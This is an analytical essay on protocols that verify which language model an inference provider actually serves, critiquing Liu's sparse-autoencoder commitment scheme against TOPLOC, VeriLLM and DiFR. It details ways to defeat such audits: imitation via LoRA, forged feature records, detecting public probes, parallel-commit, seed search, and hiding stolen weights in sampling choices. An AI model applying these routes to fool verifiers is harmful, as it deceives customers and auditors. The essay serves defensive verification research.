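For Qwen3-1.7B, Liu used a transcoder instead of an SAE. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wider layer, with few active units, that approximates one of the model's own layers. Its features therefore describe what that layer computes. Liu took the transcoder from mwhanna's public collection, *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, which covers models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

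### From the answer to the verdict

The SAE, the layer it reads and the scoring rule are all public. A session runs as follows:

1. The provider runs the model on the user's prompt and generates the answer.
2. At the published layer, the provider uses the SAE to find the 32 most active features at every position.
3. For each position, the provider hashes these features together with the model's name, a hash of the prompt, a hash of the answer, a nonce (a number used only once) and the provider's key. Each result is one leaf of a Merkle tree.
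4. The provider combines the leaves into a Merkle root and returns the root with the answer.
5. In a random subset of sessions, the verifier picks positions at random and asks the provider to open them.
6. The provider sends the contents of those leaves, with the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root.
7. The verifier recomputes the root. If it matches, the verifier scores the opened features, and rejects the session if the score is above a fixed threshold.

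The root fixes the features at step 4, and the hashes of the prompt and answer stop the provider from opening a record it committed to in an earlier conversation.

The protocol adds little computing time on a busy server. On an L4 graphics card, computing the features and the commitment made a forward pass take 18.5% longer when the card handled one request at a time, but 2.1% longer with 32 requests in a batch. The protocol also added 224 bytes of data per request.

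### Scoring an opened position

The verifier scores an opened position by comparing it with features that M produced earlier on known text. Liu assembled a library of 96 public prompts, called probes, from published studies of circuits, which are the parts of a model that carry out a recognisable task. One type of probe mentions two people and stops where one of their names belongs. Others test facts, arithmetic, syntax or the continuation of a repeated pattern.

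The same model's activations vary slightly with numerical precision and kernel. For each of a probe's 32 most active features, the library therefore stores the mean activation μ and the standard deviation σ over several such settings.

In the appendix on forgery, Liu scores each opened position by comparing it with the whole library, which takes 96 × 32 = 3,072 comparisons. If the opened record contains the feature being compared, with activation v, the penalty is |v − μ|/σ. If it doesn't, v counts as zero and the penalty is |μ|/σ. The score, called joint-z, is the average penalty, so a low score means a close match.

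Here is the same calculation for a made-up library with two probes, A and B, and two features for each.

| Probe | Feature | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose M processes probe A again, and its two most active features are feature 5 at 10.5 and feature 8 at 5.8. The penalties against A's entries are 0.5 and 0.4. The penalties against B's entries are 1.8 for feature 8 and 9 for feature 20, which is missing. The average of the four penalties is about 2.9.

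Liu averages over many probes because a single probe may miss a substitute that closely resembles M. In a simulation, each attacker mixed 0.2% of a substitute's features with 99.8% of M's. With one probe, an attacker scored higher than an honest run 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 96 probes, this rose to 93%, with most of the improvement coming from the first 32 probes.

### How honest runs set the threshold

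For Qwen3-1.7B, Liu collected 112 scores from honest runs of M. The first 64 came from two number formats, eight random seeds and four positions, all with one attention kernel. The other 48 came from two number formats, three new seeds, four positions and two kernels, PyTorch's MATH and EFFICIENT_ATTENTION. The scores ranged from 0.243 to 1.509, and the highest became the threshold. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had 64 honest runs each and a threshold of 1.09.

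The Qwen3 threshold is the highest score among the 112 honest runs, so none of them could exceed it. Liu uses the lack of false alarms in these runs to calculate an upper limit of 2.64% on the false-alarm rate, at 95% confidence. This calculation is valid only if the runs are independent and the threshold was chosen without looking at them. The 112 runs cover only 28 combinations of format, kernel and seed, with four positions each. In the first 64 runs, scores at the four positions had a correlation of 0.88, so the 112 runs provide much less information than independent runs would.

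Liu had set an earlier threshold of 1.13 after the first 64 runs, but 24 of the next 48 honest runs exceeded it. Most of the increase came from the new seeds, which raised the median score from 0.67 to 0.96, while the two kernels differed by under 5%. Gemma-2-2B had a more serious problem at first. Liu had estimated its standard deviations from only eight settings, and some were close to zero, so tiny rounding differences produced enormous penalties. Honest runs scored about 58 at two of the four positions until a new calibration with 32 settings lowered their scores. A provider whose hardware or software wasn't covered by the calibration could fail the check without cheating.

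### Substitutes that imitate the advertised model

A provider that runs M' must convert the hidden states of M' before it can use M's SAE, because the two models' hidden states usually differ in length and always differ in meaning. In the simplest attacks on Qwen3-1.7B, the provider multiplies the hidden states of M' by a matrix fitted to 2,000 samples of public text. Four substitute models tested this way scored between 52.4 and 81.3, or 35 to 54 times the threshold.

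A record with no features in common with the library scores 57.38. Three of the four substitutes did worse than that, and the fourth, Phi-3.5-mini, did only slightly better. The matrix also translated poorly. On text outside the fitting sample, it explained 39% of the variation in M's hidden states for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 15% for Qwen3-0.6B. For Phi-3.5-mini and OLMo-2-7B, its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. OLMo-2-7B also has about four times as many parameters as the model it was replacing, so a provider wouldn't use it to save money. These tests show that a crude imitation fails by a wide margin.

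The stronger attacks also train the substitute. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains small added matrices whose size depends on their rank. Liu gave the attacker all 96 probes and trained the LoRA matrices and the conversion matrix together to make the converted hidden states match M's. With rank 64 and 1,500 training steps, Qwen3-0.6B reached a score of 4.19, the closest any attack came to passing. The training took 24 minutes and cost about $0.32.

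Training of this kind can make the substitute a worse language model. Liu measured the damage by perplexity on the Pile, a large text collection. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts text less well.

| Advertised model | Adapted substitute | Threshold | Lowest score | Times threshold | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.509 | 4.19 | 2.78 | 21.2, 32.8 |
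| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B-it | 1.09 | 105.89 | 97 | 18.4, 8,032 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B-it | 1.09 | 43.70 | 40 | 18.5, 560 |

Gemma-2-2B-it is Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. The adapted copies in both Gemma tests were useless for writing text, while the adapted Qwen3 copy was worse than before but not ruined.

Liu tried two variations on the Qwen3 attack. The first added a term to the training objective to protect text quality, which gave scores of 6.27 and 7.48 but raised perplexity to 63.2 and 51.0. The second doubled the rank to 128 and the number of steps to 3,000, which gave a score of 6.42. The larger attack did worse than the smaller one and the quality term lowered quality, which suggests that the training was far from its best possible result. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs.

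In another set of attacks, which Liu calls white-box, the attacker can also compute how each small change to the LoRA would change the score, and can train directly to lower it. The three best-known white-box results are 4.99, 6.89 and 7.80, but those runs gave the extra training term for lowering the score a weight of zero, so the attacker didn't use this ability. Six runs on Qwen3 did use it. The best scored 7.40, with a perplexity of 243. The same settings with another seed scored 57.38, which is the score of a record that matches nothing.

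Liu attributes these failures to the SAE's encoder, which sets inactive features to exactly zero. A small change to the hidden state usually leaves them at zero, so training gets no signal about how to activate them. This hinders one training method, but another method or a larger budget might still produce a good imitation, and a provider that saves money on every request could spend far more than 32 cents.

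The detection margin does not depend much on using 32 features. One white-box attacker scored 4.64 times the highest honest score with 32 features and 4.99 times with only four. The effect of making the probes public is less clear. Liu trained a white-box attacker on 64 probes and tested it on the other 32 to see whether it had only learned the public ones. It scored 54.56 on the first group and 57.92 on the second. Both scores are close to 57.38, so the attack failed even on the probes it trained on, and the comparison can't show how a successful imitation would do on unfamiliar probes.

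All 33 attacks in Liu's main results exceeded their thresholds. Results on larger models were mixed. Without a LoRA, the conversion-only attack scored 206 against Gemma-2-2B and 280 against Gemma-2-9B, which supports Liu's claim that detection improves with a larger SAE. With a LoRA, the score fell from 106 on the smaller model to 44 on the larger one.

### Forging features without running M

A provider could also skip both M and the imitation and commit to 32 invented features. Liu works out the lowest score that any such forgery can reach against the public library.

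The calculation is exact because each feature affects the score independently of the others. An empty record scores 57.38 on Qwen3-1.7B, and adding a feature lowers the penalty wherever that feature appears in the library. A feature's best activation is a weighted median of its stored means, with more weight on entries with small standard deviations. The forger computes the reduction for every feature at its best activation and picks the 32 features with the largest reductions.

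In the made-up library with probes A and B, an empty record has penalties of 10, 12, 4 and 9, an average of 8.75. Feature 8 is the most useful because, at an activation of 6, it removes the penalty of 12 for A and lowers the penalty for B from 4 to 2. Feature 5 comes next, with a reduction of 10. A record with both features leaves penalties of 0, 0, 2 and 9, an average of 2.75. No other pair gives a lower average.

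For Qwen3-1.7B, the lowest possible score is 44.24, or 29.3 times the threshold. For Gemma-2-2B, it is 221.64, or 203 times the threshold. The minimum is high because the Qwen3 library contains 1,472 different features and a record can hold only 32. On average, two probes share only 3.52 of their 32 features, and nearly a quarter of pairs share none.

Liu also tested a forger who knows only half of the probes in the library, using 50 random splits. The median score was 40.29 on the 48 probes the forger knew and 52.61 on the other 48. A verifier that keeps changing its probes would therefore make this kind of forgery even harder.

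### The limits Liu states

Liu motivates the protocol with a provider that advertises a 70-billion-parameter model but serves a 7-billion-parameter one. The largest advertised model in the tests has 9 billion parameters. Liu says no SAE for a 70-billion-parameter model was publicly available, but a 2025 project described in the LessWrong post *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* had already used an SAE to analyze a version of Llama 3.3 70B and released its interpretability tools.

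Liu did not run a test at 70 billion parameters, relying instead on the threshold staying at 1.09 from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, and calls this evidence inductive but not conclusive. The evidence is weak because the score measures every deviation in units of the model's own standard deviation, so with good calibration, honest scores should be close to 1 for a model of any size. The threshold is therefore little help in predicting how well a substitute could imitate a much larger model.

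The threat model also excludes full retraining of a substitute to fit the library, LoRAs with a rank above 128, longer training, and conversion by anything more flexible than a matrix. Liu doesn't prove that the protocol is cryptographically sound and makes no claim about sessions that the verifier doesn't audit. Liu treats serving text from M' while committing to features from M mainly as a question of how much compute it requires, and reports that it took 97% as long as honest service on one graphics card.

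### Honest scores below the minimum

The forgery result conflicts with the honest scores. By the formula in the forgery appendix, every record of 32 features must score at least 44.24, whatever the activations are and wherever they came from. An honest provider of Qwen3-1.7B would therefore also fail the check, yet the honest runs scored between 0.243 and 1.509.

The made-up library gives the same result on a small scale. An honest run on probe A scored about 2.9, above the minimum of 2.75, because most of its penalty came from comparing the run with probe B. If the verifier had compared the run with A's entries alone, it would have scored 0.45.

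Liu apparently calculated the honest scores in this second way, by running M on each of the 96 probes, comparing the resulting record with that probe's own entries, and averaging the 96 results. The paper does not state this, but several details are consistent with it. The formula for training the white-box attacker has a separate set of activations for each probe, whereas the forgery formula has one set for all of them. The honest scores are also about the right size. If an activation is normally distributed, its average distance from its mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, and the median honest scores were 0.67 and 0.96.

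The number of honest runs also suggests that all 112 repeat the same 96 probes under different settings. Two number formats, eight seeds and four positions give exactly 64 runs, and two formats, two kernels, three seeds and four positions give the other 48. The choice of prompt isn't among these factors. Liu reports no honest scores for ordinary prompts, such as a request for a cover letter.

Both ways of scoring cause problems in an audit. If the verifier compares each opened position with the whole library, it rejects every honest provider. If it compares each position only with the entries for its own prompt, it can audit only the 96 prompts that have entries, all of which are public.

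Scoring each probe against its own entries also removes the protection against forgery. When the verifier sends probe A, the provider can look up A in the library and commit to the mean activations listed there without running M. Every penalty |μ − μ|/σ is then zero. Rounding to the 16-bit number format that Liu assumes changes each activation by at most one part in 256, so it adds at most 57.38/256, or about 0.22, to the average score over the library. The forgery would still score lower than every honest run.

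A provider that does have M can return to parallel serving, running M for the whole session when a prompt is on the public list and M' for all other prompts. The answer, features and Merkle root in the audited session are then all genuine, and the provider can open any position the verifier picks. Committing before the verifier draws the positions does not prevent this, because the provider has already recognised the audit from the prompt, much as the forger in Schnorr's protocol knew the challenge in advance.

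On this reading, the attack results show only that M' can be told apart from M when the provider also runs M' on the probes, within the training budgets that Liu tried. They don't show that the protocol catches dishonest providers in general, because a provider that recognises the probes avoids that comparison.

Secret probes would help with both problems, because a provider can't copy entries it has never seen or look up a prompt that isn't on any public list. Liu names a changing library of secret probes as a priority for future work. The verifier would still have to make the probes resemble ordinary requests, as Bruckner tried to do with everyday questions. Liu has since posted a third version of the paper, but its abstract still describes a public probe library and the same scoring rule, and doesn't mention a test on ordinary prompts.

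## Can the provider commit to genuine evidence and still serve the cheaper model's text?

Suppose a verifier repairs Liu's probe library so that the probes are secret, look like ordinary requests and give useful scores on any prompt. A dishonest provider then can't tell which sessions the verifier will audit, so it can't run M only in those. It can still cheat by having M' write the answer in every session and running M afterward.

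### Parallel commit

Liu lists this strategy among the four open to a provider and calls it parallel-commit. It works as follows:

1. The provider generates the answer with M'.
2. The provider joins the prompt and the answer into one text and runs M over it in a single prefill pass.
3. The provider commits to M's features for that text, sends the root with the answer, and opens whichever positions the verifier picks.

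The root matches and the features score as M's, so the verifier accepts.

Say the user asks for the capital of Australia, and M' answers "Sydney" where M would have answered "Canberra". At step 2, M processes a text that ends in "Sydney" and produces the hidden states it always produces for that text. The provider commits to M's real features for the word "Sydney", along with a hash of the answer the user received.

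The provider never changes a value after committing to it, so it doesn't need to break the binding property. The auditor can't catch it by opening more positions either. In the three-colouring proof, a prover without a proper colouring had to commit to at least one bad edge, which the verifier might find. In a parallel commit, every position holds genuine evidence, so a verifier who opened all of them would still accept.

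The evidence shows that M read the answer, but the customer paid for M to write it. Liu concedes that the commitment doesn't prove that the provider computed the features from the served prompt and answer. Even that proof would not be enough, because a provider using parallel commit does compute them that way.

### TOPLOC and text drafted by a smaller model

The attack was known before Liu's protocol. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a limitation of its own method, which also has the provider commit to M's internal values.

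In TOPLOC, the provider takes the 128 largest values in M's last-layer hidden states, once for every 32 new tokens. Large values are best because they vary least between machines, while values close to zero can change completely through rounding. To save space, the provider sends the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through the values and their positions, instead of sending the values and positions themselves.

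Suppose the provider kept only two values, 5 at position 2 and 1 at position 4. The line y = 9 − 2x passes through both points, so the provider can commit to just the numbers 9 and −2. If a verifier runs M and finds the largest values at positions 2 and 4, it puts those positions into the formula, gets 5 and 1, and compares them with the values from its own run. With 128 values the polynomial has 128 coefficients, and the arithmetic uses remainders, as in Schnorr's protocol, to avoid rounding. The commitment takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while the hidden states themselves would take 262 kilobytes for Llama-3.1-8B.

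The verifier needs its own copy of M. It runs M over the prompt and answer in one prefill pass and compares each value's exponent, which gives its rough size, and mantissa, which gives its digits. For the 16-bit format used in most of the tests, the verifier rejects if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much on average. In honest runs across several graphics cards and attention kernels, at most 28 exponents differed.

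Ong and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 prompts, generating 2,048 tokens for each. The verifier accepted every commitment when the provider and the verifier ran the same model, and none when they ran different ones. It also rejected every run in which the provider had secretly added instructions to the prompt, such as an order to praise tacos.

In all these tests, the commitment came from the model that wrote the text. Ong and colleagues say the method can't detect a provider that generates the tokens with a small model and then computes the committed values by running the large one over them. That provider's evidence should match the verifier's values at least as well as an honest provider's would, because it comes from a prefill pass like the verifier's, whereas honest evidence comes from decoding, which rounds slightly differently.

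Ong and colleagues call this "speculative decoding", a term that usually refers to an honest technique in which a small model drafts a few tokens, the large model checks them in one pass, and the software replaces any that the large model would not have produced. The dishonest version skips the replacement, so serving software that supports the honest technique can already do most of what a parallel commit requires.

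Liu's comparison of verification schemes nevertheless lists TOPLOC as safe against a provider that serves M' while answering checks from M and describes it as showing that the advertised model produced the served tokens. TOPLOC's stated limitations contradict both entries.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a protocol for networks of independently owned machines, describes the same attack and calls it "Forged Output via Small Model". The protocol counters it by checking whether M would have chosen the served tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an algorithm for this kind of test that needs only one prefill pass. Liu's protocol has no such test and relies on the cost of running M.

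### Liu's 97% figure

Liu argues that a provider has to run M at every position it commits to, so it needs about as much computation as an honest provider and has little reason to cheat. The evidence is one test on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, with 200 prompts and 96-token answers, in which parallel commit took 97.0% as long as honest service. Liu says the test covers one operating point and leaves out parallel hardware and the reuse of stored intermediate results.

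The argument is right that the provider needs M's hidden states at every position. But a provider that already has the text can get them by prefill, which could cost far less than generating the text with M. If M' was also much cheaper than M, the test should have shown a large saving.

Liu's account of the test doesn't explain why the saving was so small. It gives a total but doesn't divide it between M' writing the answer and M reading it. It also leaves out the name of M', the prompt length, the number of requests the card handled at once, and whether M processed the finished text in one pass. M was presumably Qwen3-1.7B, because the test used that model's threshold.

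One likely explanation is that M' was hardly faster than M. To generate one token for one user, a graphics card reads all the model's weights from memory and starts many small operations in each layer. Qwen3-1.7B has about 3.4 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits each, which an RTX 3090 can read in about 4 milliseconds. In simple serving software, starting the operations can take longer than that. Qwen3-0.6B, the substitute in Liu's closest attack, has about a third as many parameters but the same number of layers, 28, so it needs about as many operations per token. If starting them takes most of the time, the smaller model would save very little.

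The length of the answers supports the same conclusion. An honest run needs about 96 decoding steps. On an otherwise idle card, one pass over a short text should take about as long as one or a few steps, so M's extra pass should add only a few per cent to the total. If so, M' took more than nine-tenths as long as M to write the answers. A provider using this setup would then have saved almost nothing even if nobody had asked for evidence, so the test couldn't have shown that commitments remove the reason to cheat.

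Alternatively, M' may have been much faster and M's pass slow, for instance because the software ran M one token at a time. The published total fits either explanation. In Liu's other timing test, the protocol's relative overhead was almost nine times as large for one request as for a batch of 32, which shows how much fixed processing time matters for single requests. A useful test of parallel commit would pair a large M with a much smaller M', run many users' requests at once, and report the time for each step separately.

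Liu also says the lower limit on forged scores supports the cost argument. That limit concerns providers that invent features without running M. It doesn't apply to a provider that runs M and commits to the features it finds.

### How much cheaper is prefill?

Running M over finished text in one pass takes less compute than generating the text with M. Protocols whose verifiers rerun M depend on this difference, which also makes parallel commit attractive. The verifier runs the pass to check an answer, and the provider runs the same pass to forge the evidence, so forging the evidence takes as much compute as verifying it.

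Ong and colleagues say that a check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, a figure they take from earlier work on serving systems. Decoding reads the model's weights from memory for every token, while prefill, which the check uses, reads them once for the whole text. The speedup is largest when the answer is long and the card is decoding for few users.

Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference. Their formula divides the number of prompt tokens by the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer, and they set the result to 0.01. That holds only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. For the request in their own timing test, with a prompt of 512 tokens and an answer of 128, the formula gives 80%. The formula also makes little sense as a measure of computation, since the verifier has to process the answer as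 well as the prompt.

VeriLLM's measurements are more informative. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the same request took 1,278 milliseconds to generate and 33 milliseconds to verify, or 2.6% as long. But the 33 milliseconds are for a parallel prefill, and VeriLLM can split the model's layers among several verifiers working at the same time. If three machines each worked for the full 33 milliseconds, for example, their combined time would be almost 8% of the generation time. A single provider running the whole model would have to pay for all of that work.

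A busy commercial service gains less from prefill. When a card decodes for many users together, it produces one token for every user each time it reads the weights, so decoding wastes much less of the card's capacity. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference despite small numerical differences, says that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding in practice. On that estimate, M's pass over an answer takes between a fifth and a third as much card time as generating it.

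### What committing first costs a cheater

A simple calculation shows how much these estimates matter. Suppose generating an answer costs 1 on M and 0.10 on M', and running M over the finished text to produce evidence costs v. Assume also that the verifier audits 1% of sessions and that prompts are short enough to ignore.

If the verifier asks for evidence after the answer, plain parallel serving costs 0.10 + 0.01v per session on average. If every answer must come with a commitment, the provider has to run M every time, and the cost rises to 0.10 + v.

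| Cost of M's evidence, v | Cheating when evidence comes on request | Cheating when every session needs a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.1025 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.1001 | 0.11 |

With v = 1, committing first works very well, because cheating costs 10% more than honest service and a provider that wants to save money has no reason to do it. With v = 0.01, the requirement raises the cost of cheating only from about 10% of the honest cost to 11%, so the provider still saves 89%. In the middle row, where prefill costs a quarter as much as decoding, the provider saves 65%.

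Commitment therefore adds 0.99v to the cost of cheating, and parallel commit saves money whenever v is below 0.90. The previous section's estimates of v for short prompts are all well below 0.90. Once every session needs a commitment, auditing a larger share of sessions or imposing a heavy fine makes no difference, because the provider has already paid for the evidence and passes the audit.

Long prompts change the result because M must process the prompt whether the service is honest or dishonest. The next table again assumes that prefill costs a quarter as much per token as decoding, and that M' costs a tenth as much as M for the whole request. The unit is the cost of generating one token on M.

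| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Honest service | M' writes the answer | M reads prompt and answer | Cheating as a share of honest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 400 | 412.5 | 41.3 | 112.5 | 37% |
| 512 and 128 | 256 | 25.6 | 160 | 73% |
| 10,000 and 10 | 2,510 | 251 | 2,502.5 | 110% |

A provider could decide for each request whether to cheat, and do so only when cheating would save money. It would use M for a ten-word verdict on a long report, and M' for an essay written from a one-line prompt. It doesn't know the length of the answer in advance, but it can often guess from the prompt.

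Both tables count only computation. Committing first also creates a practical difficulty, because the provider has to send the root with the answer. When checks come later, a provider can collect them and answer them in one batch on M, as Liu points out. With commitments, it needs M available all day, and M's pass may delay the end of each answer. A provider with several cards could reduce the delay by having M process the text in pieces while M' is still generating it.

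The requirement does stop resellers that have no copy of M and only forward suspected tests to the official service. An ordinary API doesn't return hidden states, so these resellers can't produce M's features for any session unless they find someone who will run M for them.

### The comparison with SVIP

Liu's main evidence that committing first closes the gap is a comparison with a check modelled on SVIP. The comparison covers eleven attackers, four imitating Qwen3-1.7B and seven imitating Gemma-2-2B. With the same scoring rule and thresholds, the SVIP-style check missed all eleven and the commit-open protocol caught all eleven.

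In both halves of the comparison, every attacker served text from M'. Against the SVIP-style check, each one ran M when the verifier's probe arrived, but against the commit-open protocol, each one committed to evidence from M', converted to look like M's. Liu explains the result by saying the commitment ties the features to the M' that served the text. But the commitment fixes whatever features the provider puts in it, and a provider that can run M for a probe can also run it before committing.

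The results for all four combinations follow from the scoring rule:

| Source of the evidence | Check after the answer | Commitment sent with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| M | accepted (Liu's eleven misses) | accepted |
| M' | rejected | rejected (Liu's eleven detections) |

Liu's comparison covers the top left and bottom right cells. Within either row, the order of events does not change the verdict. The change from eleven misses to eleven detections comes from moving to the bottom row, which removes the attacker's use of M.

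The eleven misses are also less independent than they appear. When the evidence comes from M, the verifier never scores anything from the substitute, so the choice of substitute can't affect the result. The SVIP-style half therefore repeats one result per advertised model across the different substitutes.

Liu could defend the unequal treatment on grounds of compute, since an attacker needs M for only a few sessions in one half and for every session in the other. That defence depends on v, which the comparison doesn't measure. The defence is also weaker for SVIP as Sun and colleagues published it, where a cheater already has to run M over every prompt. Moving to commit-open would add only the compute for running M over the answers, which is very little when the answers are short.

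### Who computed the committed values?

A provider using parallel commit doesn't even have to own a machine that can run M. In *Non-Delegatable Commitments*, Fuchsbauer, Garimidi and colleagues (2025) point out that with standard schemes, a committer can pay someone else to produce both the commitment and the openings. This is harmless in a coin flip, which only requires that Alice can't change her bit. It is a problem when people treat a commitment as proof of work done, such as storing a file, because participants can outsource the work and still claim credit for it.

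Outsourcing works because anyone who has the message and the random string can compute the same commitment. Liu's protocol includes the provider's public key in every leaf of the Merkle tree, but the key is public, so a helper can also add it to the hash. The leaf therefore identifies a provider but doesn't show that this provider computed anything.

Fuchsbauer and colleagues propose a commitment that requires a private key to form and is designed so that delegating this step necessarily reveals the key. They build it from a polynomial commitment scheme, which lets someone commit to a polynomial and later prove its value at chosen points, and they prove it secure assuming the hash function behaves like a random function. A provider that let another company make its commitments would therefore give that company the power to act in its name.

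This would not be enough to stop a provider from buying M's features. The helper could run M over the prompt and answer and send back only the features, and the provider could then form the commitment with its own key. Sending the features takes little bandwidth. With 32 features per token, and four bytes for each feature's number and two for its activation, they come to 192 bytes per token, or about 77 kilobytes for a 400-token answer. A provider that runs both M and M' on its own machines doesn't need a helper at all.

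## What ties the commitment to the text the user received?

A parallel commit passes the audit because its evidence shows only that M processed the answer. *DiFR* calls this kind of evidence a proof of "reconstructability", meaning that some run of M produces these internal values on this text, but the text could have come from any source.

To close the gap, a verifier must connect M to the choice of each token. It can check that M would have chosen the same tokens, or make the provider commit to the scores behind each choice and prove that those scores lead to the served text. It can also rely on evidence from something the provider doesn't control, such as a secure processor or a recording device on the network cable.

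### Sampling with a fixed seed

A verifier with its own copy of M can run it over the prompt and answer to see what probability M assigns to each token. This check exposes a crude substitute, but plausible text passes because M could have written many different answers. For example, finding "Sydney" in the answer doesn't prove cheating if M gives that token a probability of 25%. A provider can also adjust a substitute's text to pass the check. In one of *DiFR*'s tests, the researchers lowered the temperature of a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B until its text was, on average, as predictable to the full model as the full model's own text. A detector based on average surprisal then did little better than guessing.

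The verifier can do much better if it knows which random numbers the provider used. Serving software computes these numbers from a short value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. vLLM, a widely used serving program, turns them into a choice of token with the Gumbel-max method:

1. For every token in the vocabulary, the software uses the seed to compute a number u between 0 and 1, and turns it into a noise value g = −ln(−ln u).
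2. It multiplies g by the temperature T and adds the result to the token's logit.
3. It picks the token with the highest total.

Over many seeds, this picks each token exactly as often as softmax prescribes. For any one seed, the choice is fixed.

Here is an example with a vocabulary of three tokens and a temperature of 1. The logits are made up.

| Token | Noise from the seed | M's logit | M's total | Logit of M' | Total of M' |
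|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.09 | 3.0 | 3.09 | 2.4 | 2.49 |
| Sydney | 0.51 | 2.0 | 2.51 | 2.6 | 3.11 |
| Melbourne | 1.50 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.4 | 1.90 |

With this seed, M picks "Canberra" and M' picks "Sydney". M would also pick "Sydney" with about a quarter of all seeds, but not with this one, so a verifier who knows the seed can tell that something is wrong.

*DiFR* turns this into a score called Token-DiFR, the gap between M's highest total and M's total for the token the user received. Here it is 3.09 − 2.51 = 0.58. If the user had received "Canberra", the score would have been zero. The method caps the score so that one very unlikely token can't dominate the average.

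The verifier gets all the scores from a single prefill pass over the served text. Generating its own answer with the same seed and comparing the two would be unreliable, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word and everything after it. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though the software always took the most probable token. In the prefill pass, M is given the served words at every position, so one difference doesn't affect the later comparisons.

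The provider doesn't have to send extra data for this check because the evidence is the answer itself, which the provider can't replace once the user has it.

### What the token check can detect

*DiFR* reports its results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9993. But a verifier that accuses companies of fraud must raise very few false alarms. When the researchers counted only settings with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the figure for 300 tokens fell to 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.0000. A subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results at 8 bits, took about 10,000 tokens to detect as reliably.

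The check needs this many tokens because most of them give no information. The copies with 4-bit weights picked the same token as the full model 92% or 93% of the time. Even with the wrong seed, the models matched on 76% to 85% of tokens, because the text often has only one sensible continuation. A one-line answer is therefore weak evidence, and for subtle changes the verdict applies to a large batch of answers, not to each one.

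The controlled tests changed M's precision, temperature, seed or sampling code, but none replaced M with a smaller model. A smaller model's output should differ from M's more often than a compressed copy's does, which would make the smaller model easier to catch, but *DiFR* doesn't measure how much easier.

Honest providers running the same model can also produce different tokens. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision with another common software library, 95% of its tokens matched the reference, fewer than for the copy with 8-bit intermediate results. They left that library out of their main baseline and say that users must decide which differences they accept. A verifier that accepted both libraries would find it hard to detect the 8-bit change.

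For short answers, *DiFR* adds a second check, Activation-DiFR. The provider multiplies M's hidden states by a random matrix that shrinks them to a few numbers, and the verifier compares these with its own. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. On its own, this check can't stop a parallel commit. *DiFR* argues that a cheater would have to run M anyway and so would save no compute, but like Liu's version of the argument, this doesn't account for prefill taking much less compute than decoding. The paper recommends using both checks where the stakes are high, because the hidden states reveal small changes to M and the tokens show whether M would have chosen them.

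At temperature zero, the software ignores the noise and always takes the token with the highest logit, so a verifier doesn't need a seed. The researchers used this to audit five public services offering Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025. Groq and Silicon Flow scored about as expected for the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explains much of their deviation.

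*DiFR* points out that a dishonest provider could run M only for requests at temperature zero. The same problem would arise with seeds if auditors were the only customers who set them. Seeds therefore work against parallel serving only if every request has one, so that the verifier can decide afterwards which answers to check.

### Who chooses the seed?

If the provider chooses the seed, it can do so after M' has written the answer. It runs M over the finished text once to get the logits, then tries seeds until it finds one with which M would have picked the same tokens. Each attempt takes little compute because only the noise changes. For the one-word answer "Sydney", it would need about four attempts on average.

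The chance that a random seed fits a whole answer equals the probability that M assigns to that answer. *DiFR* measured an average surprisal of 0.38 per token for text that Qwen3-8B wrote itself. At that rate, about one seed in 45 fits an answer of ten tokens, but only one in 10⁶⁶ fits an answer of 400 tokens. Text from M' would usually be harder to fit, though a verifier that tolerates a few mismatches makes it somewhat easier to find a seed that fits. If one seed determines all the noise, searching for such a seed is therefore practical only for short answers. A provider that could choose a new seed for every token could fit an answer of any length, one token at a time.

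Someone other than the provider must therefore set the seed before generation starts. A customer who suspects the provider can pick a random seed and send it with the prompt, which vLLM already allows.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers an attacker who has taken over a company's servers and tries to steal a model by hiding its weights in ordinary answers, which an accomplice collects by posing as a customer. If the attacker can choose between seeds, or restart the model until a useful one comes up, the choice can carry a hidden message even though every token passes the check. The paper therefore requires a trusted random number generator, ties each seed to one request, and limits and records retries.

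In its strictest design, a trusted system computes the noise for each token by hashing a secret key with the seed and all the text so far. The server must commit to each token before it can get the noise for the next. This is the order of events in Schnorr's protocol, repeated at every token.

### How much freedom does rounding leave?

A fixed seed doesn't determine every token, because two totals can be nearly equal. In the example, "Canberra" leads by 0.58, so a rounding difference of 0.02 has no effect. If it led by only 0.01, the same difference might make an honest provider's hardware output "Sydney".

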